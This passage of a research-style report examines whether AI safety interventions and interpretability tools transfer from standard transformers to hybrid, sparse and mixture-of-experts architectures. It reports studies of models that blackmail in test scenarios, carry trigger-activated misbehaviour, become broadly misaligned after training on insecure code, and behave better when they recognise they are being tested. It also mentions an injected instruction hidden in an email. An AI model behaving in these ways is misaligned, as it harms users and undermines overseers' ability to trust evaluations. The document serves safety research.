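Supporters of this argument accept that it has limits. It excludes methods that rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and most of it assumes that the new system still learns from large amounts of data by gradient descent. It also applies mainly to procedures, and whether a result carries over depends on how much it relies on the way a particular network generalises from its training data.

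### Removing dangerous knowledge

Data filtering relies on generalisation less than most interventions do, because a network can't memorise a document that isn't in its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models whose weights anyone can download. Such models need unusually durable safeguards because users can retrain them at will.

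The team used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 relevant documents. A keyword search for these terms then cleared roughly 92% of the pretraining documents without further checks. In one version of the filter, a small trained classifier reviewed some of the remaining documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. In the strictest version, the team removed everything the keyword search had caught. The full two-stage pipeline needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

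Researchers trained several transformers of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, filtering text about one subject out of the data for some of them. The filtered models did poorly on multiple-choice questions about that subject, but their general abilities were unaffected. They also showed substantial resistance when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of related text over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

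Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information placed in its prompt, for instance through a search tool. None of the tested defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with retrieval.

A hybrid or looped model trained on the same filtered data should also lack the removed facts, but its remaining risk could differ from a transformer's. A network that uses long documents better would gain more from a search tool, and one that can reason more internally might reconstruct some missing facts from harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested only transformers, so the size of these effects is unknown.

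### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Alignment pretraining, which adds documents about AI systems that behave well to the training data, depends much more on generalisation, because the model has to apply descriptions of other AI systems to its own choices. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the opposite concern, that agents trained on stories of misaligned AI might behave as the stories lead them to expect.

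The experiments by Tice and colleagues show that such effects are hard to predict even when the architecture stays the same. Removing most discussion of AI from the data lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, while adding good examples lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51% on questions that matched the documents but had no effect on other questions.

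All the models then went through the same post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, using 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline model trained without them. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the baseline, so post-training had reversed the apparent effect of those documents, which a team that knew only their contents would probably not have predicted.

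Repeating this on every new architecture would take a lot of compute, as each of these training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit with less compute by adding the documents only during midtraining, the last 10% of the base model's training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) applies one such procedure, using between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, to two Gemma 3 models and to GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture of experts, which didn't need a different method.

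Geodesic Research, a safety laboratory founded by members of the same team, writes that frontier companies now use these techniques in production, but that the techniques do not solve every problem once a model goes through production post-training. O'Brien, who worked on both the filtering and the alignment pretraining experiments, reports that alignment pretraining did not stop models from becoming broadly misaligned when the team later trained them on risky advice.

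### Changing what training rewards

A training objective is the quantity that gradient descent tries to improve. Many objectives for post-training refer only to outputs. Direct preference optimisation, which Tice and colleagues used on their pairs of answers, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

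Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ is the better answer and $y^{-}$ is the worse one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The formula does not refer to attention heads or layers.

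Even so, the formula needs the probability of a whole answer. Any model that generates one token at a time, including hybrid and looped models, can compute this by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. Diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once, can generally only estimate it, so developers can adapt the method for them but can't reuse it unchanged.

Honesty training can also work on outputs alone. In confession training, the model gives its answer, then reports in a final turn whether it broke any instructions or took shortcuts. Training rewards the report for honesty, regardless of the answer's quality. Developers could apply this to any system that can answer questions about its own conduct, although a different network might not learn to report as honestly.

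Other objectives do refer to the network's internals, which makes the training method more dependent on architecture. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. They had to choose which layers to modify, and picked every fifth layer from 5 to 30. A team working on a looped transformer would also have to decide whether to apply the change on every pass through a layer.

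### Constitution-based training on a hybrid model

Constitution-based training starts from a written description of how a model should behave. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* trained Gemini 3 Flash first on documents describing the traits it should have, then on conversations in which it shows them. Training on these conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training examples.

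One experiment of this kind used a model with a hybrid architecture. A team that included some of the researchers behind alignment pretraining worked with the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B* (2026) describes as a hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers with a mixture of experts. The team generated 394 million tokens of documents about 40 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained the model on an even mix of these documents and ordinary pretraining text, and trained a control model on the ordinary text alone.

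They tested the models after midtraining, again after training on conversations, and then after training on unrelated mathematics problems. In scenarios where blackmail was possible, the constitutionally trained models blackmailed less often than the control, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points at the three stages. These models also did better than the control at every stage on safety questions unlike those in their training documents.

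Other gains disappeared during the training on conversations. Right after midtraining, the models had been better at resisting pressure from a user, resolving conflicts between values, and behaving the same way whether or not they were told in the prompt that someone was watching.

The lasting gains resemble what Tice and colleagues found in standard transformers, where the effect of documents about good behaviour survived later training. This is some of the best evidence that a result of alignment pretraining, and not just the procedure, carries over to a hybrid model. But the two teams used different documents, tests and model sizes. Nobody trained a standard transformer of 120 billion parameters on the same documents, so the hybrid design could have had anything from no effect to quite a large one.

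Young and co-authors obtained a more specific effect in Nemotron 120B. They trained it on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only when a newly invented token switches on a special mode. The model learned from these descriptions alone to misbehave in that mode while staying aligned outside it.

### Emergent misalignment outside the dense transformer

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, while a version trained on secure code gave none. The training data are easy to reuse,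 which makes this a convenient test of whether different architectures generalise from the same data in the same way.

Few researchers have tried it on models other than dense transformers, in which every token uses the same feed-forward networks. The available results are mixed.

| Model | Design | How researchers trained it | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | Small added matrices | Almost none |
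| Qwen3.5-27B | Hybrid | All weights | Clear |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Hybrid with mixture of experts | Both ways, separately | At most 0.6% of answers |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Mixtral-8x7B | Mixture of experts | On insecure code and unsafe medical advice | Less in sparser models |

The Qwen3.8-27B result comes from the largest comparison. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets. They then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out any item from the same subject area as the training data. For each behaviour $b$ they calculated

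$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)},$$

where $r_b(M)$ is the rate of misbehaviour before training and $r_b(M')$ the rate afterwards. If a model deceived in 50% of cases before and 70% after, for example, the score would be 0.4, because the rate rose by two-fifths of the amount it could have risen.

Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. One could conclude that the hybrid design protects a model, but Domingues and colleagues suspect their training method. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

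$$W = W_0 + c\,BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. At rank 32, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, so training adjusts only 320,000 numbers. The constant $c$ sets the strength of the change.

Developers using LoRA have to choose which matrices to adapt, and the usual choice is based on the standard transformer. In Qwen3.8-27B, LoRA changed the feed-forward networks in all 64 layers, but it changed attention in only the 16 layers that use softmax. In the other 48 layers, it left the part that moves information between tokens unchanged. The training ran without errors and converged, but it may have had a weaker effect than in the other models. Someone repeating an experiment on a new architecture could easily mistake a weaker effect of this kind for safety.

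In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen3.5-27B, rather than using LoRA. This model also uses linear attention in most of its layers, and training on insecure code made it broadly misaligned. Adding a few random tokens to a question could move its average score for harmful answers across a range of about 70 points out of 100, so its answers were not uniformly harmless. A hybrid design therefore doesn't prevent emergent misalignment by itself. But the two studies used different versions of Qwen and different questions, so they can't confirm that LoRA caused the near-zero score.

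Nemotron 3 Nano rarely gave misaligned answers under either of two training methods, so the method doesn't explain the result. At a hackathon in January 2026, a two-person team trained the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, once with LoRA and once by adjusting all 31.8 billion parameters. The misalignment rate never exceeded 0.6% in samples of 1,200 answers taken at many points during training. The fully trained versions gave nine answers, out of 10,800, expressing a wish to be free from constraints, while the original model and the version trained on secure code gave none. The team ran each condition only once and checked most answers by keyword search and by hand, so the low rate is more reliable than the small differences within it.

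Their main explanation is the mixture-of-experts architecture. If the router sends code to certain experts, training on bad code should mostly change those experts rather than the ones that handle ordinary conversation. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* supports this, as it found less emergent misalignment in sparser models. But it compares only three models, which differ in much more than sparsity. Li and colleagues also found little misalignment in GPT-OSS-120B, a larger mixture of experts, after training it on insecure code.

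These results make sparsity a more likely explanation than linear attention for any protection that exists. But newer training methods could also be responsible. Gemma-4-31B, which had the second-lowest score (0.079) in the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, was one of the two most recent models, along with Qwen3.8-27B. Separating these explanations would require a pair of models that differ only in architecture, and none of these teams had one. None of them tested a diffusion language model or a looped transformer either.

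Small details of the data can matter as much as the choice of model. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that the apparently rapid recovery of misaligned models after a little good training largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Two architectures could therefore seem to differ because one is more sensitive to a superficial feature of the data.

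### When harmless data carry a hidden trait

Subliminal learning is the clearest example of a data effect that depends on more than the data. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for instance, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and train a student model on the rest. The student may then name cats as its favourite animal, even though the training data never mentioned cats.

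Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), who discovered the effect, did not see it when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a common origin could matter. Suppose both start with parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher's trait corresponds to a small change $\delta$. The student learns to match the teacher's output on some input by reducing the squared error. If $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters, and $\eta$ is the step size, the student's first step is approximately

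$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta \approx \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^{2} \ge 0.$$

The product on the right cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves somewhat towards it. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. But the result only makes sense if the two models' parameters correspond. If the teacher is a standard transformer and the student is a Mamba model, $\delta$ doesn't describe any change to the student.

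The calculation gives the direction of one small step, which doesn't show that a noticeable trait will appear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it often doesn't. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training with LoRA at rank 32, this rose to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only to 12.9% without that prompt. The effect weakened at both low and high ranks and vanished when the team trained all the weights. It appeared in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

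A reviewer could therefore read every number in such a dataset and still not know how it would affect a model, because that depends on which model is trained on it and how. A change of architecture may help, since hidden traits should be less likely to pass from an old transformer to a new kind of student. This is less certain for a hybrid made by converting a trained transformer, because it inherits many of the original weights.

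### A new architecture could learn a different lesson

Critics of the data-centred view can extend this point to ordinary training data. A new network trained on the same documents about well-behaved AI might apply what it learns to fewer situations, or to different ones. Its test results might also mean something different, since a questionnaire that reliably identifies flattering transformers could fail to predict flattery in another kind of system. Model organisms have a related weakness, because misbehaviour that researchers train into a new network might not resemble what would arise naturally.

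Supporters can point to the evidence that networks trained on similar data learn similar features. They can also point to a regularity in how emergent misalignment spreads. Before training a model on harmful data, Li and colleagues recorded its activations on the training prompts and averaged them to get a central point $\mu$. For each test prompt $x$ with activation $h(x)$, they measured the distance

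$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \mu\big),$$

which is close to 0 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. After training, the prompts nearest to the harmful data produced the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfectly consistent decline.

The pattern also held for the hybrid model, Qwen3.5-27B. With insecure code as the training data and 2,000 ordinary user prompts as the test, its correlation was −0.86, compared with −0.64 to −0.84 for three other models. Two GPT-OSS models, both mixtures of experts, also showed a negative correlation. This suggests that these designs generalise from bad training data in a similar way. However, a developer can't use the correlation to predict how much misbehaviour to expect overall, and calculating it requires access to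 activations, so a method based purely on data and outputs could not use it.

The same experiments suggest that changing the dataset can matter more than changing the network. Li and colleagues trained one transformer, Olmo-3.1-32B, on bad medical advice, then removed a direction associated with misalignment from its activations, which cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. When they instead removed a direction they had found in the same model after training on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28%. Because the finding did not transfer between two datasets on one transformer, it gives little basis for predictions about a different architecture.

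Supporters can still reply that researchers should repeat the experiments on each new architecture. This is a good answer if researchers do so before developers deploy the model widely, and if they check that their tools still reach the parts of the network they are meant to change.

Choosing suitable tests is also harder than reusing old ones. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions most researchers use. In 68% of pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight behaviours, most often deception. A single score that can miss such differences between familiar models is a poor basis for concluding that a new architecture behaves like an old one.

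### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural evidence has another weakness that would remain even if the architecture never changed. A model may recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better, it will look safer than it is. This could happen with any design capable enough to tell a test from ordinary use.

A model can also respond to cues without any intention to deceive. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines ways to counter emergent misalignment, including mixing harmless data into the training set and training on harmless data afterwards. These measures worked on standard tests, and the models gave acceptable answers to simple questions such as how to make money quickly. But the models could still misbehave when a prompt contained certain cues, so anyone relying on the standard tests would have wrongly concluded that the problem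 was gone.

Defenders of behavioural testing reply that this is a reason to design better tests. Researchers can give a model the same task with and without a statement that someone is monitoring it, and treat any difference as a warning. The constitution-based experiment on Nemotron included such a comparison. Automated auditors can also search a much larger number of realistic situations than people could write by hand. These measures work on any architecture, but they only catch cues that the testers or their auditing tools vary. A model might also behave as if it were being monitored even when told that it isn't.

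Another way to check is to look inside the model. Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, to detect evaluation awareness that a model had not expressed in its output. Behavioural tests are among the methods that survive a change of architecture most easily, but here they partly depend on tools that may not survive it. If developers switch to a new design and must rebuild these tools, they could still run every behavioural test immediately, but for a time they would be less able to tell whether the model had recognised the tests.

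## How far frontier models have already moved from the standard transformer

Developers of the strongest open-weight models have already changed most parts of the standard transformer. Tan and colleagues classified the attention designs of 58 model releases. Hybrids, which combine different kinds of attention, made up none of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from the first nine months of 2026. Their definition of a hybrid includes models that use softmax attention throughout but limit some layers to recent tokens, so these figures overstate the spread of linear attention.

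Their comparison of eleven high-scoring open models from September 2026 found that five contain linear-attention layers. Another five use only softmax attention but restrict or compress what some or all of the layers read. The last, K2-Horizon, uses full softmax attention in every layer. A model's score depends on much besides attention, so the comparison can show which designs developers use but not which works best.

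### Linear attention in most layers

Qwen3.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, repeats a pattern of four layers. Three use a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet, and the fourth uses softmax attention. Gated DeltaNet combines two ways of reducing interference in a fixed-size memory, which are to let old content fade and to correct what the memory returns for a key. The memory $S_t$ changes with each token according to

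$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1}\left(I - b_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + b_t v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

Here $k_t$ is the token's key scaled to length 1, $v_t$ is its value, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The model calculates $a_t$ and $b_t$, both between 0 and 1, from the current token.

The first term erases part of the old memory. Multiplying by the bracket removes a share $b_t$ of what the memory returns for the new key, without affecting content stored under keys at right angles to the new one. The factor $a_t$ then shrinks everything that is left. The second term writes the new value under the new key at strength $b_t$.

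In the three-token example from the first section, the memory after two tokens was (10, 20), and the third token had the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 30. Before the update, the memory returns 22 for that key. If $b_t$ is 0.5, the update erases half of that 22, which leaves the memory at (3.4, 11.2), and an $a_t$ of 0.9 then shrinks it to (3.06, 10.08). The write step adds half the new value, (9, 12), to give (12.06, 22.08). The third key now returns 24.9, between the old 22 and the new 30, and the first key returns 12.06 instead of 10.

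Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses a refinement of Gated DeltaNet called Kimi Delta Attention. It has a separate fading factor for each entry of the key, where Gated DeltaNet has one for the whole memory (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). In the example, the model could halve the first number in the memory and leave the second alone, turning (10, 20) into (5, 20) before it erases or writes anything. If all the factors are equal, the rule is the same as Gated DeltaNet's.

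Kimi K3 is also much larger than most hybrids. Moonshot AI's model documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, 69 with Kimi Delta Attention and 24 with softmax attention. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, every fourth layer up to layer 92 uses softmax attention, as does layer 93. Moonshot had tried the same arrangement in a smaller model, Kimi Linear, where 7 of the 27 layers use softmax attention.

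Those 24 layers use multi-head latent attention, a version of softmax attention that stores one compressed vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. Each vector has 512 numbers of two bytes each, so the cache takes $24 \times 512 \times 2 = 24{,}576$ bytes per token, or about 25 gigabytes for a million tokens. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) estimates that this is roughly one-thirteenth of what Llama 3.1 70B, a standard transformer from Meta, would need. The cache is smaller because the model has fewer softmax layers and stores less in each one.

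NVIDIA has gone further in the same direction. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with a few softmax layers for exact lookup. NVIDIA first used this design in a model with 31.6 billion parameters, then in one with 550 billion (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026), and kept it for the next generation (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). IBM's hybrid Granite 4.0 models have nine Mamba-2 layers for every softmax layer. Kimi Delta Attention has also spread beyond Moonshot. Tan and colleagues list it in 34 of the 45 layers of GLM-5.3-Flash.

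Hybrid designs mainly affect the methods in group 1, which need attention patterns or a KV cache. A detector that tracks attention patterns has no softmax weights to read in 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers. The softmax heads in the other 24 layers may also work differently from those in most transformers. Most transformers encode each token's position explicitly, which helps a head find, for example, the previous token. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) points out that Kimi K3 has no such encoding in any layer. Its softmax heads probably get much of their information about word order from the linear-attention layers, so researchers might have to explain those layers to explain the heads.

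Probes and other group 2 tools can still read activations, because every layer produces a vector for each token. But the memory matrices hold information about earlier text that might not appear in those vectors until a later token retrieves it. Researchers can still run the methods in groups 3, 4 and 5 on models with linear attention.

### Softmax attention that reads less

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, kept softmax attention but reduced how many earlier tokens each token attends to. In DeepSeek V3.2, released in 2025, a small module scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention step uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores, about 2% of a 100,000-token text. The model still stores an entry for every token, and each attention weight still refers to one token.

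DeepSeek's next generation merges tokens as well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention that alternate through the network. One compresses the cache and then selects from it, and the other compresses it much more heavily. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that a smaller version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 41 layers that can reach back through the whole text. In 21 of them, a scoring module selects at most 512 cache entries. The other 20 read a cache with one entry for every 128 tokens, so a text of a million tokens becomes about 7,800 entries.

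In those 20 layers, an attention weight refers to a block of text instead of a single token. If an attacker hid a 20-token instruction in an email, the instruction could share an entry with 108 tokens of harmless text, and a high weight on that entry wouldn't show which part had influenced the model. Anyone adapting the prompt-injection detector from the first section would have to accept this coarser information or rely on other layers.

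*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model that departs further from the standard design. Its first two layers read only recent tokens, and the other 38 use a newer form of compressed sparse attention. Tan and colleagues report that some layers reuse keys, values or selections from earlier ones. Deleting an entry from a shared cache to test its importance could therefore disturb several layers at once.

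The same model has an "encoder" of 20 layers followed by a "decoder" of 20. It activates 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it generates text. These figures suggest that the decoder layers largely skip the prompt. If so, a probe in the upper half of the network would have few or no prompt activations to read, which would affect group 2, although a probe in the lower half could still work.

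Full softmax attention lets a token attend separately to every earlier token. Counting the layers that use it shows how much of it is left in these designs.

| Model | Layers counted | Full softmax attention | What the other layers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard transformer as deep as Kimi K3 | 93 | 93 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 24 | 69 use linear attention |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 | 16 | 48 use linear attention |
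| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 | 0 | 21 select up to 512 entries, 20 read blocks of 128 tokens |

For a researcher who studies attention patterns, Kimi K3 thus offers about a quarter of the material that a standard transformer of the same depth would. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has softmax weights in all 41 of the layers counted, but none of those layers shows how the model weighs every token in a long text against every other. (The count leaves out layers that read only a short window of recent text.)

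Some designs combine linear and sparse attention. According to Tan and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every sparse-attention layer, and GLM-5.3-Flash has 11 sparse-attention layers and 34 linear-attention layers. Neither model has a layer with full softmax attention.

Five of the eleven models compared lack such a layer, but all eleven have some layers that can look up stored entries from earlier text. None relies on linear attention alone.

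### Feed-forward networks split into experts

Mixture of experts is more common than either change to attention. Ten of the eleven models in the comparison activate only some of their parameters for each token. Developers use the design because it lets them add parameters, and so knowledge, with much less extra computation than a dense model would need.

The newest models use a very small share of their experts for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts per token, and adds two shared experts that process every token. The model activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or just under 4%. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a similar layer that selects six of 128 experts per token and also has two shared ones.

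Kimi K3 also compresses each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the selected experts process it. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses the same technique, called LatentMoE. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* attributes a 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over the previous model, Kimi K2, to the new architecture, data and training methods together, but doesn't report how much each change contributed.

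This change mostly affects group 2. Probes can read the residual stream as before, but it is harder to explain what a feed-forward layer does. A router that selects 16 of 896 experts has more than $10^{33}$ possible selections, so researchers can't examine them one by one. They have to find regularities in how the router selects experts, a problem that doesn't arise in a standard transformer.

Mixture of experts does not directly affect attention patterns, so group 1 methods can run wherever the softmax layers remain. Methods in groups 3 to 5 can also run, but emergent misalignment is weaker in sparser models, which suggests that data interventions may have different results in them.

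### New connections between layers

Two recent designs change the residual stream. It had seemed the most stable part of the transformer, because linear attention, sparse attention and mixture of experts can all leave it unchanged.

In a standard transformer, each layer receives the starting vector plus the sum of everything that earlier layers added. Kimi K3 replaces this fixed sum with a weighted one, using a method that Moonshot calls Attention Residuals. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that the model's 93 layers form eight blocks. Before each attention step and each feed-forward step, the model calculates

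$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i,$$

where the vectors $s_i$ are the starting vector, a summary of each completed block and the running total within the current block. There are never more than nine of them. The weights $\alpha_i$ depend on the vectors themselves, so they can differ from one token to the next.

Suppose one block contributes 4 in some direction of the residual stream, and a later block contributes 6. In a standard transformer, every layer after that would receive 10. With Attention Residuals, one layer might give the two contributions weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and receive 4.2, while the next uses 0.2 and 0.8 and receives 5.6. One layer can therefore receive very little of an earlier block's contribution, and a later layer can still receive most of it.

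*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the original method as losing the ordinary residual stream at each block boundary, where the running total restarts. It proposes keeping the stream and adding the weighted contributions to it. This would preserve more of the structure that interpretability researchers are used to, but Kimi K3 uses the original method. Raschka reports that Attention Residuals give a small, consistent improvement and add about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of use.

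DeepSeek changed the residual stream in another way, with manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which widen it into several parallel streams. Each layer reads a mixture of the streams, adds its output back to them in varying amounts, and mixes them with one another. The method first appears in a DeepSeek flagship in the V4 series, while V3.2 still has ordinary residual connections. V4.1-Flash uses a modified version.

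The constraint in the name keeps this mixing from making the numbers grow or shrink out of control. The mixing weights form a table in which no entry is negative and every row and every column adds up to 1. If two streams hold 10 and 2, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 for the first stream and 0.25 and 0.75 for the second, the streams hold 8 and 4 after mixing. The total is still 12, but some of the first stream's content is now in the second.

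Both designs affect group 2, particularly the practice of dividing a prediction among the components that contributed to it. In a standard transformer, a researcher can treat a component's output as a fixed amount that stays in the stream. In Kimi K3, the output's influence also depends on the weights that each later layer assigns to it. In DeepSeek-V4, it also depends on how the layers in between mix the streams. Researchers can still calculate these quantities from the model's weights and activations, so the analysis is more complicated but still possible. Later experiments address whether probes and steering vectors still work. Groups 1, 3, 4 and 5 don't depend directly on how layers pass their outputs to one another.

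### Developers who kept or restored full attention

The move away from full softmax attention has been uneven. In 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax released large hybrid models that used linear attention in most layers. Its next-generation model, described in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), uses full softmax attention in all 62 layers. The paper attributes the change to a "preference for full attention in large-scale settings".

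MiniMax gave more detailed reasons when it released M2 in October 2025. Its hybrids had matched full attention on common benchmarks, but at larger scale they were weaker at complex, multi-step reasoning. The software for running linear attention was also less mature, which reduced the expected savings. The first reason also matters for safety research, because it means two architectures can look equal on standard tests and still differ on harder tasks.

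MiniMax's return to full attention lasted only one generation. Tan and colleagues list MiniMax-M3, from June 2026, with three full-attention layers and 57 sparse-attention layers. MiniMax hasn't gone back to linear attention, but M3 has much less full attention than M2, and less than even Kimi K3. MiniMax's history is therefore better evidence against a steady shift to linear attention than for the survival of the standard design.

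Other developers have stayed closer to the standard transformer. *K2-Horizon* (2026) states that its models retain the established transformer architecture. The family ranges from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, and the three larger dense models use the same depth, width and number of attention heads as Qwen3 models released in 2025. The researchers made some changes, including a gate on the attention output and a component called mixture-of-value attention, but a group 1 method should need less adaptation for these models than for any of the hybrids.

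The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters and 61 layers. Every layer uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache but still lets each token attend to all earlier ones. Like Kimi K3, the model is a mixture of experts, and its feed-forward networks differ from the standard design in 60 of the 61 layers. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that are even closer to the standard transformer. They have 26 to 40 layers, all of which combine softmax attention with an ordinary feed-forward network.

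Researchers can still get small and medium-sized standard transformers, and developers continue to release new ones. Standard transformers are much harder to find among the largest open models. K2-Horizon and A.X K2 remain competitive at that size with full attention, but both are mixtures of experts.

### What the closed companies disclose

The evidence so far comes from open models, which are not the strongest. Moonshot wrote in July 2026 that its Kimi K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. The companies that build the leading models publish far less about those models' architecture.

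Google has described Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers. This confirms one change from the standard design, but it omits the number of layers and experts, the type of attention, and whether the residual connections are standard. The term "transformer" is also used loosely. DeepSeek says that V4 retains the transformer architecture, even though the company has changed the attention, the cache and the residual stream.

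OpenAI described GPT-4 in 2023 as a transformer-style model and declined to give further details of its architecture, citing competition and safety. GPT-OSS, the open models it released in 2025, are mixtures of experts in which half of the layers have full attention and the other half attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. OpenAI's closed models may be quite different.

Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new Claude models, report many safety tests but do not describe the network's layers. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability researchers analysed attention heads, feed-forward layers and a residual stream in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so that model had the main parts of a transformer. Outsiders can't tell from this how the company has built its models since then.

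OpenAI's hiring shows that it is looking for new designs. The Information (2026) reported on 17 June that Noam Shazeer was leaving Google to join the company. Shazeer co-invented the transformer, helped develop mixture of experts, and had been a technical leader of Gemini. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* describes his new role as lead for architecture research. According to Long Yue (2026) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the job covers new architectures and further development of the transformer. The appointment makes it less likely that OpenAI regards the current design as finished, but it is weak evidence about what the company will release.

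This secrecy limits some safety methods more than others. Outside researchers can run behavioural evaluations on a closed model without knowing how it works. They can't run methods from groups 1 and 2 without access to the internals, and they can't judge from public information whether a finding from an open transformer is likely to apply to a closed model. Company staff can check this, but outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

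### Gradual change or a break?

The engineering has changed gradually. Developers replaced one part at a time, usually to process long texts with fewer computing resources, and often tested the new part in a smaller model first. Raschka describes Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, with LatentMoE as the one new component. The models still consist of stacked layers, generate one token at a time and learn by gradient descent. Some developers have also returned to earlier designs, which would be harder if each new design were incompatible with the last.

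Kimi K3 differs from a standard transformer in three-quarters of its attention layers, almost all of its feed-forward layers, its residual connections and its treatment of word order. None of these changes alone makes it a new kind of network, but a researcher who moved directly from a standard transformer to Kimi K3 would have to adapt to all of them at once. If a tool failed, the researcher would find it hard to tell which change had caused the failure.

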